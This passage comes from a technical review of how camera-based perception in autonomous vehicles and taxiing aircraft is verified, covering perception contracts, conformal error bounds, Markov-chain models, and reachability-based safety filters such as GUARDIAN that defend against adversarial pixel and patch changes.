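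The rate also depends on which images the testers choose. On the images from their simulated landings, Li and colleagues measured 98.6% compliance instead of 92.4%, and for the drone it was 93.6% instead of 72.4%. A vehicle that spends its time in harder states than those in the test set would have a lower rate. For this reason, Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their rate as a probability of safety.

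A violation need not cause a departure. If the circle is too small, an estimate can fall outside it and still be harmless, like the offset errors between 16 cm and 1.04 m in the worked cell. Even a dangerous estimate usually has to be repeated before the car departs. Suppose the car is at the outermost state of that cell, 1.2 m left of center and pointing 15 degrees outward, and false estimates turn the wheels fully to the left. One false estimate moves the car out to 1.41 m, two to 1.64 m and three to 1.89 m. If the estimates are then correct, the car starts moving back at once. A fourth false estimate takes it to 2.14 m, past the limit. Four estimates take only 0.4 seconds, so a shadow or marking that stays in view could easily last long enough.

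Perfect compliance would not be enough either if the car could reach a state that has no allowed set. In the LaneNet study, the sets cover headings up to 15 degrees. By the formulas above, again assuming no average bias, a car 1.2 m out and pointing 15 degrees inward can comply and still end the step pointing almost 16 degrees inward. The direction is harmless, but the one-step proof does not cover what happens next. A proof for all time would need allowed sets for every state in an invariant set.

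### Correcting estimates during driving

A contract gives the allowed estimates for a known true state, but a moving vehicle has only the estimate and needs the set of true states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) introduced contracts that map each estimate to its possible error. In a similar example from a *Nautilus* article on perception contracts, a driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit.

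In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply this to a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. They train a Bayesian neural network on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. The network's coefficients are random, so repeated runs on the same estimate give a range of possible states. The correction picks the riskiest of these, the one closest to leaving the lane, hitting the vehicle ahead or turning sideways, and the controller acts as if that state were true.

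Miao and colleagues tried 54 combinations of three tracks, six weather conditions and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with true positions, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used camera estimates. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those drives by 2.8% on average. They traced the 12 remaining failures to true states outside the predicted range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

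The results depended heavily on the controller, not only on the weather and track. Each controller had 15 unsafe cases. The correction fixed all 15 for a simple geometric controller, 12 for a version of the Stanley controller and 6 for a controller that steers toward a point further ahead.

Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the range always contains the true state. The proof also assumes that any command that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This assumption is reasonable for braking, since braking that is hard enough for a 10 m gap is also hard enough for a 20 m gap. It fails for steering, because the rightward command a car may need near the left edge of the lane would take it out of the lane near the right edge. No ranking of states by risk can satisfy the assumption at both edges. The theorem therefore supports the correction of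 following distance, but the evidence for lateral deviation comes from the simulations.

### Frame certificates as evidence of compliance

Testing shows whether perception meets the required accuracy on one image. A frame certificate can extend that result to every allowed change to the image, provided the image is labeled with its true position.

In the worked cell, suppose the car is 0.9 m left of center and points 12 degrees outward, and the network estimates 0.85 m and 11 degrees. A certificate proves that the allowed changes to the image shift these estimates by at most 6 cm and 3 degrees. The total error is then at most 11 cm and 4 degrees (0.07 radians). The estimate is therefore within √(0.11² + 0.07²) = 0.13 of the true state, inside the circle of radius 0.16, so every changed version of the image complies.

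If the certificate allowed a shift of 15 cm instead of 6, the total offset error could reach 20 cm and the check against the circle would fail. The car would still be safe, because an offset error of 20 cm changes the steering by 1.8 degrees and the heading error adds 4, for a total of 5.8 degrees, which is less than the margin of 9.5. It is therefore better for the verifier to bound the steering angle directly than to bound the two estimates and compare them with a circle.

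Testers could then report the share of test images that comply under every allowed change, the counterpart of certified accuracy for a classifier.

Astorga and colleagues suggest that network verifiers could check a network against its contract, but none of these studies does so. LaneNet takes 393,216 numbers as input, about 3,000 times as many as the small runway network, and Li and colleagues say their own perception software is far beyond what verifiers can handle.

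The small runway network would be a better place to start, because Katz and colleagues have already connected it to an image generator. For each cell of an invariant set, a verifier could check that the network produces an allowed estimate for every generated image. If every cell passed, the network would fully comply, though only on generated images. Each check would be independent, so the excess from one time step would not carry over into the next.

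## Statistical bounds on perception error

A compliance rate describes single images, but a vehicle is safe only if its errors stay small enough throughout a drive. From sampled images alone, engineers can prove that the errors on a new drive will stay within a bound with a stated probability, as long as the drive comes from the same source as the sampled drives. They cannot rule out that some image will cause an error above that bound.

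### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates such a bound from a calibration sample, a set of errors from images with known true positions. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, sort the N errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this position is greater than N, the sample is too small to give any bound.

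Suppose we have 19 runway images, and the two largest cross-track errors are 0.7 m and 1.1 m. The 90% bound is the 18th smallest error, 0.7 m, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 95% bound is the 19th smallest, 1.1 m. A 99% bound would require a 20th error, so 19 images are too few to give one.

The rule works because a new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it falls in the lowest 18 with probability 18/20. This holds for any network and any error distribution, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 errors is equally likely. Errors on independent images from one fixed source are exchangeable, but errors on consecutive images from one drive generally are not, because neighboring errors resemble each other.

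The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples we might have drawn. A sample with mostly easy images gives a bound that is too small. With 19 calibration images, about 8% of samples give a bound that covers less than 80% of new images. With 1,999, the coverage is almost always between 88% and 92%.

### From single frames to whole drives

The simulated car that uses LaneNet takes 200 images in a 20-second drive. If each image has a separate error bound, the probability that at least one bound fails is no more than the sum of their failure probabilities (the union bound). For 99% confidence over the whole drive, each bound may therefore fail with a probability of at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005, so it must hold with a probability of at least 99.995%.

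Under the position rule, a 99.995% bound requires at least 19,999 calibration errors. With exactly that many, the bound is the largest error in the sample. The errors for any one frame have to come from separate drives, because images from the same drive are not exchangeable. A guarantee that covers 20 seconds therefore requires at least 19,999 recorded drives of 20 seconds each, or about 111 hours of driving.

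The union bound requires no assumption about how the errors are related. Assuming independence would hardly help, since each frame's error would still have to stay within its bound with probability 99.99497%. The union bound is loosest when failures cluster. If glare spoils 50 images in one drive, all 50 count as failures, although only one drive failed.

A better method scores each drive by its largest error and applies the position rule to the scores. Ninety-nine drives are enough for 99% confidence. The errors within a drive may depend on each other in any way, because the method compares only whole drives.

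On the runway, a suitable score is the largest absolute value of the combined error e_p + 0.59e_θ during a run. If engineers record 999 runs and the 950th smallest score is 1.4 m, the combined error in a new run stays within 1.4 m with at least 95% probability. When the error stays within that bound, by the linear calculation, an aircraft that starts on the centerline and parallel to it stays within 1.01 × 1.4 = 1.41 m of the centerline, which meets Boeing's limit of 1.5 m.

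The recorded runs also show the lateral deviation, so engineers could apply the rule directly to each run's largest deviation, without using the equations of motion. *SAVER* takes a similar approach on the runway, sampling whole runs to see where the aircraft is after 100 m. For one number, such as the largest deviation, the direct bound will usually be tighter, because a reachable set also accounts for error patterns that never occur. The advantage of bounding the errors is that the result holds for errors within the bounds in any order, and engineers can see which errors use up the margin.

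### Bounds that depend on the vehicle's state

A single error bound for a whole drive has to cover the largest error at any point in it. If a network errs by 2 m near the runway's edge and by 0.2 m elsewhere, the analysis has to allow for 2 m everywhere. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing the states into regions and giving each its own bound. A drive's score for a region is the largest error made while the vehicle is in that region.

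The union bound is taken over regions instead of frames. For 95% confidence overall with seven regions, each regional bound must hold with 99.3% probability, and 139 drives are enough for this. If all the regional bounds hold, the sets computed by worst-case reachability analysis contain the run, so they contain at least 95% of runs.

The test system was a car in a valley. Its engine was too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it had to rock back and forth to gain speed. The controller received the car's true speed and a network's estimate of its position from a grayscale image. The network was trained on images with varying contrast, but the tests used blurred images. The bound remains valid because the calibration images had the same blur.

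Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Choosing regions and setting bounds on the same runs would make the bounds too optimistic. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, placed the boundaries between regions. It gave more weight to frequently visited regions and to early errors, because any excess in an early reachable set grows at every later step.

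Their baseline, a 2024 method by Cleaveland and colleagues, weights each time step differently, so that steps with small errors get tighter bounds. The table gives the widest reachable set over 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long:

| How the error bound varies | Widest reachable set |
|---|---|
| One bound everywhere | 0.939 |
| By time step | 0.225 |
| By position, seven equal regions | 0.203 |
| By position, seven optimized regions | 0.115 |

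The optimized regions halved the width compared with the time-based bounds, but the computation took five times as long. A set that straddles two regions has two error bounds, so the program has to follow both cases separately. With only two regions, even optimized ones, the result was worse than with the time-based method.

These widths are for starting positions in the middle fifth of the range, but the 95% applies to the full range because the calibration runs started anywhere in it. If all the violations came from the middle fifth, up to a quarter of the runs starting there could break the bounds.

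In a follow-up, Geng and colleagues gave the time-based method more data for choosing its weights, and the width of its widest set shrank to 0.177. The widest set with the seven regions was still 0.115, so their advantage fell from 49% to 35%. The widths summed over all 90 steps were 4.360 for the regions and 5.508 for the time-based method, so the regions' total was 21% smaller. The analysis took 256 hours instead of 48.

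The follow-up also lets the confidence differ between regions, as long as the allowed failure probabilities add up to 5%. A region with a few very large errors can then have a larger share of the 5%, so that its bound excludes those errors.

Its second test is a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. The car uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, instead of a camera. A network estimates the car's heading and offset from a reference path using 21 of these distances. A particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once, then smooths the estimates over time. Errors were largest near the corner, so the regions divide the track by two-dimensional position.

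Here the best regions reduced the area of the reachable sets by only 0.5%, from 2.469 m² with the best time-based bounds to 2.456 m². The reachable sets stayed 20.95 cm from the walls with the regional bounds, compared with at most 19.99 cm with the time-based bounds. The regional bounds also held in 97.5% of test runs, more than the 95% required, so they could probably be tighter. The test shows that the method can handle two-dimensional regions, but it is not evidence about camera-based steering.

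In both tests, the calibration runs have to use the same controller as the final system. A different controller would take the vehicle to different states, where the errors might be larger.

### A Markov chain for the runway

Instead of bounding the errors, Păsăreanu and colleagues count how often each kind of error occurs. They divide the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right. They then run Boeing's network on 11,108 images with known positions and record the results in a confusion matrix, a table of true against estimated values. For heading, the matrix is:

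| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 1,972 | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become the probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the model draws a random estimate with probabilities that depend on the true state, the controller chooses a turn, and simple rules determine how the aircraft moves. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead off the taxiway. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the network's size.

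They also test a check that rejects suspicious images. On separate images, they looked for patterns of activity inside the network that went with errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. The check rejects any image that produces one of these patterns. The system then takes another picture, or aborts after ten rejections in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass, with an average error of 1.07 m, compared with 1.19 m on the full set.

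Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting probabilities. Working them out from the chain they print gives the figures below, for an aircraft that starts in the middle band and points straight ahead. The first three rows are the steps of the likeliest short path off the taxiway:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft wrongly turns right | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| In the next band, it fails to turn back | 19.9% | 14.9% |
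| In the outer band, it fails again | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| Off the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Off the taxiway within 29 moves | 21% | 14% |

These figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents, since the model aircraft jumps sideways by a whole band at a time. They are also calculated as if the measured percentages were exact. To allow for sampling error, Păsăreanu and colleagues compute confidence intervals with a second program, but it could handle only three moves within two hours. The intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as right. Even though such an error never occurred in 2,101 images, its true rate could still be about 0.14%.

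The method assumes that the images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The chain therefore treats failures at successive steps as independent and multiplies their probabilities of 26.6%, 19.9% and 17.2%. A marking that stays in view breaks this assumption. If the cause of the first wrong turn also made the next two failures certain, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves would be about 27% instead of 0.9%.

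The check also assumes that images fail independently. If each has a 17.9% chance of failing, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 30 million, so the aircraft in the model almost never aborts. But glare that spoils one image would probably spoil the next nine too. In the model, the aircraft also stays still while the system takes new images, whereas at 5 m/s and one image a second, it would travel 50 m over ten images.

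### Bright and dark runways

Lighting is one cause of persistent errors. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the Boeing images into a bright set and a dark set. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each set and defined a scenario as a fixed number of steps (here 20) under one condition.

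The program computes a matrix A and a vector b for each scenario. A gives the probability of moving from each starting state to each final state without failing, and b gives the probability of failing from each starting state. Two scenarios in a row have the matrix A₁A₂ and the failure probabilities b₁ + A₁b₂. The program therefore has to analyze each scenario only once, and can then combine the results for any sequence with a few multiplications and additions.

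The table gives the highest probability of failure over two scenarios. Failure means more than 8 m of cross-track error or 35 degrees of heading error. In each column, the aircraft has the stated start with a probability of at least 90%, and the remaining starts are the worst possible:

| Light | Centered and straight | Far right of the taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
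| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Light drawn at random at every step | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The last row uses one chain for all the images, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did. For a centered start, its figure is ten times the figure for a bright runway and little more than half the figure for a dark one. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the high probabilities literally, because their model of the aircraft is just as coarse.

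If nobody knows in what order the conditions will come, a probabilistic version of the induction argument still gives a bound. It needs a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be that has two properties. From any start that meets the condition, every scenario fails with a probability of at most ε, and an aircraft that has not failed meets the condition again at the end. After k scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

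1 − (1 − ε)^k

Watson and colleagues prove this with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark lighting, so the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios. For bright light alone, they prove it with ε = 0.01, so the bound is 9.6% after ten scenarios.

A persistent marking could also be a scenario, with its own confusion matrix, that lasts for the few images in which the marking is visible. But someone has to identify each such condition beforehand and collect images of it, and the chain still draws images independently within a scenario.

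### Testing a guarantee in a new environment

Distribution shift, a change in the source of the images, invalidates both conformal bounds and Markov chains. No calibration sample taken in the morning, however large, would have included the afternoon shadow that disrupted Boeing's network.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether a guarantee carries over. They replace each probability in the chain with a confidence interval. In the runway data, for example, the network classified 744 of 1,972 right headings as straight, which gives a 95% interval from 35.6% to 39.9%. The model checker uses the worst-case probabilities within these intervals and the worst-case position within each cell.

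This guarantees, with confidence 1 − α in the data, that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. The printed procedure divides α among the possible estimates in one cell but not among the cells, and one example has 1,008 cells. For all the intervals to hold at once with the stated confidence, the union bound would have to cover the cells too, which would make the intervals wider.

For a new environment, the engineers collect new images and calculate from them which error rates are plausible in each cell. The share of plausible rates that lie inside the old intervals is the confidence that the old model still applies in that cell. Peper and colleagues use the median over all cells as the overall confidence. Wider intervals make the old model more likely to apply but lower the probability of safety it can guarantee.

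In a simulated task, an agent moved toward a target whose position it could estimate only with noise. The confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests without a shift and 0 in ten tests with one. This result is limited because even the smallest of the ten shifts cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, for which an engineer most needs the test, because they could not tell whether the old model still applied.

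The median is also a risky choice for a vehicle. Up to half the cells can have lower confidence, and these might be the ones near the runway's edge, where errors do the most harm. The theorem that extends the guarantee to a new environment justifies using the lowest confidence over all cells, but that value is often very low simply because some cells contain few images.

The second test uses the car in the valley, with noisy images. The reported safety probabilities of 99.91% are for runs that start high on the hill at or near top speed, only a few steps from the goal. Neither test involves steering along a runway or lane.

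### Images chosen by an attacker

The probabilities above apply to images that arrive by chance. If a bound holds in 99% of ordinary drives, the other 1% contain images on which the network's error exceeds the bound. An attacker who can recreate the effect of such an image with a sticker can cause the error on every drive. Drives under attack are not exchangeable with the calibration drives, so the 99% guarantee does not apply to them.

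Adding random disturbances to the calibration images does not make the bound hold under attack. A conformal bound from the random-search runs by Julian and colleagues would have looked reassuring, but calculated pixel changes of the same size drove the aircraft off the runway. Adding known attacks to the sample covers only attacks of those kinds, and only if they are no more common in operation than in the sample. The test by Peper and colleagues would need images of the attack before it happened.

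A frame certificate can cover changes an attacker chooses. Engineers could score each calibration image by its error plus the largest shift the certificate allows, and apply the position rule to these scores. But an attack also changes where the aircraft goes. If the calibration drives stayed near the centerline, their scores are weak evidence of the error on images taken after an attack has pushed the aircraft 5 m to one side. Drawing calibration images from random positions across the whole runway would include such views, but the bound would still fail at a small share of positions, and the attacker could steer the aircraft toward them.

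## Using frame certificates while the vehicle is moving

A vehicle can also compute a certificate for every image while it drives. The certificate bounds how far the true position can be from the estimate, and a safety filter can then replace any steering command that might lead off the runway. The filter needs the set of states that still leave enough room to recover, which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute.

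### Steering as a game against disturbance

The method treats driving as a game between two players. One steers and tries to keep the vehicle safe, while the other chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, to try to make it fail. The safety margin c(x) is negative when the vehicle fails. On the runway it is 10 − |p|, the distance in meters to the nearer edge. The value V(x) is the smallest margin during a run from state x if both players play optimally.

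In discrete time, Rober and colleagues calculate it backward from the last step T:

V_T(x) = c(x)

V_k(x) = min( c(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}( f(x, u, d) ) )

Here u is the steering command and d is the disturbance. Because of the minimum with c(x), a run that leaves the runway counts as a failure even if the aircraft returns. As T grows, V converges to a fixed function. The states with V ≥ 0 form the safe set, from which some steering keeps the vehicle safe whatever the disturbance. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) points out that this set is the largest control invariant set within the safe region.

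If there is no disturbance, we can work out V for the runway by hand. At a steering limit of 12 degrees, the aircraft turns in a circle with a radius of 23.5 m. If it points outward by an angle θ, it moves another 23.5(1 − cos θ) meters outward before it is parallel to the centerline, so

V = 10 − |p| − 23.5(1 − cos θ)

An aircraft pointing 10 degrees outward needs 0.36 m to turn back and is safe up to 9.64 m from the centerline. At 30 degrees it needs 3.15 m and is safe only up to 6.85 m.

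For most systems there is no such formula, and a program calculates V on a grid of states.

### Finding failures and checking controllers before deployment

If the controller is fixed, the steering player has no choices left, and the program needs only the controller's command at each grid point. Chakraborty and Bansal used this to look for failures without a formula for the camera. Their grid combined 101 cross-track errors, 101 heading errors and 101 distances along the runway. A flight simulator rendered the image at each of these roughly one million points, and they recorded the resulting steering command. They then compared the unsafe set with the one for a network that makes no errors.

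The unsafe set was larger to the right of the centerline than to the left, because the camera is on the right wing and sees less of the runway from there. It was also unusually large for an aircraft starting on the right, 110 m along the runway, in the morning, which led to the discovery of the marking that the network mistook for the centerline. At night, an aircraft with the same start taxied safely because the marking was too dark to see. An aircraft starting at 190 m, near the left edge, taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night, when the centerline was hard to see.

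The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid state would have taken 67.5 days, and random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find the marking failure once. But the grid points are 22 cm apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it, and each calculation covers one time of day, so the method can find failures but cannot prove there are none.

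Lin and colleagues replaced the simulator images with a bound on the perception error and let the second player choose the error. With a fixed controller, the steering depends only on the true state and the error, so the controller can be treated as part of the aircraft's motion. The standard game would not work here because it lets the steering player see the true state. The runway steering law is simple enough that the worst error is always at one end of the error range. Each calculation of V took at most 2 seconds, so it was practical to compare many steering gains.

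The original controller gains were not safe with error bounds that covered 99.7% of the test errors, but some other gains were. Retuning the controller can therefore make up for slightly worse perception.

Lin and colleagues also tested a simulated lunar rover. They ran 10,000 simulations with random perception errors from each grid state, but these missed many of the unsafe states that the game identified. In a separate comparison, NNV, a tool that moves sets of states forward step by step, gave unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, and the ratio grew with the length of the run.

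### One frame through GUARDIAN

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a module could take over control when the camera captures an image like those that caused known failures. A safety filter needs the vehicle's position but not a list of such images.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) explains why looking up V at the estimated state is unsound. The true state may already be unsafe when the estimate reaches the boundary, and the size of the error changes as the vehicle moves. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated car had to drive around an obstacle while its position measurements became noisier. It collided in 93% of 2,000 runs without a filter and in 61% with a filter that treated the estimate as the true state.

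GUARDIAN, the method of Rober and colleagues, looks up V for every state the aircraft could be in. Suppose that an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. The following frame uses invented numbers and leaves out disturbances:

1. From the received image, the network estimates that the aircraft is 6.0 m left of the centerline and pointing 2 degrees outward. The steering law commands 5.3 degrees to the right.
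2. CROWN, the bounding method described earlier, finds the range of outputs for all images within ε of the received one. It returns 5.4 to 9.1 m and 1 to 9 degrees. The original image is one of these images, so the estimate from it must lie in these ranges.
3. Even on the original image, the network can be wrong, here by up to 0.5 m and 1 degree. Adding this gives a box from 4.9 to 9.6 m and from 0 to 10 degrees, which contains the true state.
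4. The filter calculates where the aircraft would be 0.1 seconds later from each state in the box. The worst case starts at 9.6 m and 10 degrees and ends at 9.69 m and 9.5 degrees. From there, even the hardest turn would take the aircraft out to 10.01 m, so V is negative and the filter rejects the command.
5. The filter then picks the command with the highest worst-case V, which is full right, 12 degrees. In the worst case the aircraft is now at 9.69 m and 8.8 degrees, and the hardest turn keeps it within 9.96 m.

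If the aircraft really was at 6 m, the original command would have been safe. It was overridden because any state in the box could have been the true one.

### Why the aircraft stays in the safe set

The proof is by induction. Rober and colleagues show that if the true state is in the safe set now, it will still be there at the next step. This follows immediately when the chosen command is safe for every state in the box, because the box contains the true state.

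The harder case is a box for which no command works. If it extended to 9.8 m and 10 degrees outward, nothing could save an aircraft in that corner. The true state is still in the safe set, though, so there is some command that would keep it there. The filter doesn't know which command that is, but it may know the direction. Near the left edge, steering further right never makes things worse for the next step. Full right is therefore at least as good for the true state as the unknown safe command. The proof needs two assumptions:

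- **A shared safe direction.** Near the boundary of the safe set, V is smooth, and for any convex group of states there, steering further in one direction never lowers the next V for any of them.
- **A small enough box.** Whenever the filter acts, each state in the box is either near the boundary or far enough inside that every command is safe for one step. The states that are not far enough inside must fit into one convex region near the boundary, so that they share a safe direction.

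Engineers can check the first assumption in advance, but the system has to check the second during operation because it depends on the current box, whose size depends on how sensitive the network is to changes in the current image.

In the runway example, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees outward can safely take any steering command for the next 0.1 seconds if it is within 9.46 m of the centerline. Only the far corner of the box above lies outside that limit, and every state there is safer with more steering to the right. A box that reached both edges of the runway would fail the check, since steering fully right helps an aircraft at the left edge but could send one at the right edge off the runway. Rober and colleagues do not say what the vehicle should do when the check fails. A taxiing aircraft could brake, but their model has a fixed speed.

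### The runway test

Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on the usual 8-by-16-pixel runway images, with ε = 0.021 (about 5 gray levels out of 255). The attack used projected gradient descent, a standard search for harmful pixel changes. The simulation also disturbed the aircraft's motion by up to 0.02 m/s in each direction and 0.01 radians per second in heading.

Without the filter, the attack drove the aircraft off the runway, but the filter kept it on the runway from the same start. The calculations took 0.032 seconds per step on a desktop processor, about a third of the 0.1 seconds between commands.

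Julian and colleagues found no failure below a pixel limit of 0.028 in their stress tests, but their aircraft took one image a second and had a slightly different steering law. Whether a given pixel limit is safe may therefore depend on details of the loop such as the image rate and steering law.

The hard case in the proof also occurred in the test, between 233 and 236 m along the runway, where the box extended beyond the safe set. The filter commanded full right, and the aircraft remained safe. To see whether other states in the box would have been safe too, Rober and colleagues drew 100,000 starting states from the first box and moved each one forward under the same commands, with random disturbances. If a state fell outside the box for the next image, they moved it back in, because it would otherwise contradict the image. None of the trajectories left the runway.

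These trajectories illustrate the theorem but do not give a failure rate for GUARDIAN. They all share the images and commands of one run, and a real aircraft could not follow a trajectory that is moved back into the box.

A second test shows the benefit of recomputing the box for each measurement. A simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, and an attacker could change each distance slightly. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the attack caused larger errors in some places. GUARDIAN's boxes grew where the errors were larger, and the filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary there. All 20 sample runs in each layout stayed safe, while a filter that trusted the estimate allowed violations. On a runway, the boxes could grow between painted dashes, where Julian and colleagues found that pixel changes had the largest effect on steering.

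### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

A control barrier function h offers another way to build a filter. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The filter picks the allowed command closest to the original one. This needs no grid, but somebody has to find a suitable h, and the condition assumes that the state is known.

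Dean and colleagues dealt with measurement error by making the condition stricter. Their measurement-robust version evaluates it at the estimate and requires

dh/dt − e(A + B|u|) ≥ −α(h)

Here e is the largest possible error in the estimate, and A and B limit how fast the terms in the condition change with the state. If some command always satisfies the condition, the true state stays in the safe set. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the approach on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera (*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, 2021). GUARDIAN's published tests are all simulations.

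Two later versions avoid some of these requirements. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) adds a different term that engineers can design without knowing the size of the error. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adjusts such a term during operation to make the filter less cautious.

Rober and colleagues compared all three with GUARDIAN on a system with a single state x, which has to stay between −1 and 1. The command sets its speed, up to 1 in either direction. The estimate is

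x̂ = 4 · sigmoid(4y) − 3

where y is a measurement with an error of up to ε, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve is steep near x = −1 and almost flat near x = 1. With ε = 0.1, the estimate can therefore be wrong by about 0.4 near the lower boundary but only by about 0.02 near the upper one.

The controller first steers toward −0.95 and then toward 0.95, while the measurement error always makes x look higher than it is. Without a filter, the estimate would reach −0.95 when the true state was −1.35. By the formula above, a filter has to stop the estimate at about −0.61 to keep the true state at −1, but it can let the estimate go all the way to 0.95 at the other end. The results were:

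| Filter | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe, cautious only near the lower boundary | Safe, and more cautious |
| Measurement-robust barrier | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | No command meets the condition |
| Robust barrier | Safe, but equally cautious at both boundaries | Leaves the safe set |
| Adaptive robust barrier | Leaves the safe set at the lower boundary | Leaves the safe set |

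The robust barrier uses one maximum error everywhere, so it is equally conservative at both ends. When errors are large, both robust versions guarantee only that the state stays in an enlarged safe set.

With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, we can see why the measurement-robust condition fails. At an estimate of 0, h is 1 and A and B are both 2, so the condition becomes e(2 + 2|u|) ≤ 1, where e is the largest possible distance between the true state and the estimate. If ε is 0.1, e is 0.33, and standing still satisfies the condition. If ε is 0.2, e is 0.70, and no command satisfies it, although the worst possible state is still 0.3 from the boundary.

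GUARDIAN's second assumption is easy to check here. The guarantee holds unless the box extends beyond both −0.9899 and 0.9899, the limits within which any command is safe for one step. With this estimator, the box would extend beyond both limits only at an ε of about 0.75.

The comparison favors GUARDIAN, but it covers only one small system, and the barrier methods were not designed for attacks. Their main advantage, that they need no grid, also does not show in a system with one state.

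### Limits of the filter

The guarantee assumes a limit on the network's error on clean images. Rober and colleagues assume engineers can determine this limit by calibration after training. If the error on even one clean image exceeds it, the true state may lie outside the box, and the proof no longer applies.

A larger limit is safer but makes the filter intervene more often. A limit that varies with position, like the regional bounds discussed earlier, would fit better, but it would have to hold for every position the aircraft could be in, not only the estimated one.

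Larger images are another obstacle. As the network grows, CROWN's computing time increases polynomially and its bounds tend to loosen, which makes the box larger. Training can help. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes a network that finds the center of a path in images of 112 by 112 pixels, about 98 times as many pixels as in the runway images. Its developers trained it by searching for the small pixel changes that shift the output most and penalizing those shifts.

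The proof also requires a single control input. Steering commands can be ordered from left to right, and the most extreme command in the safe direction is at least as good as any other. Combinations of steering and braking have no such order. In the landmark test, Rober and colleagues split the motion into two independent directions with one input each, but a car's steering and speed are not independent.

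More state variables make the grid impractical. For an indoor robot with five state variables, Chakraborty and Bansal needed 24 million grid points and about 6.5 days. Neural networks can represent V without a grid, but a learned V may be wrong. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), a verifier proves that a fixed backup controller keeps a model of the system inside the learned safe set.

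Finally, GUARDIAN calculates V as if the steering player will always know the true state and accounts for uncertainty only in the current frame. Paudel and Borquez include the estimate and its uncertainty in the state of the game, so their filter can act before the uncertainty grows. In the obstacle test, none of the 2,000 runs with this filter ended in a collision. But the car's state grows from three numbers to nine, and they use a learned V. Their guarantee is also weaker because it assumes normally distributed errors and applies to each instant, not to a whole run. The probability is at least 98.9% at each instant, but the union bound over 200 instants would give no guarantee.

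### Replacing the pixel bound with a patch certificate

An attacker who wanted to change every pixel would have to alter everything in the camera's view or break into the system. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, give this as a reason to verify networks against patches instead. An attacker can place a patch, such as a sticker on the runway, without access to the aircraft.

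In GUARDIAN, only the second step would change. The verifier would bound the network's output over all images that differ from the received one only inside a single patch of an assumed size. If the attacker has added one patch of that size, the original image is among them. The rest of the filter and the proof would stay the same, because they only require that the box contain the true state.

The simplest method is to check each patch position separately, which takes 105 checks for a patch of 2 by 2 squares. If most of the 0.032 seconds per step is spent on verification, running the checks one after another would take about 3 seconds, or 30 times the interval between commands. Running them in parallel would shorten this.

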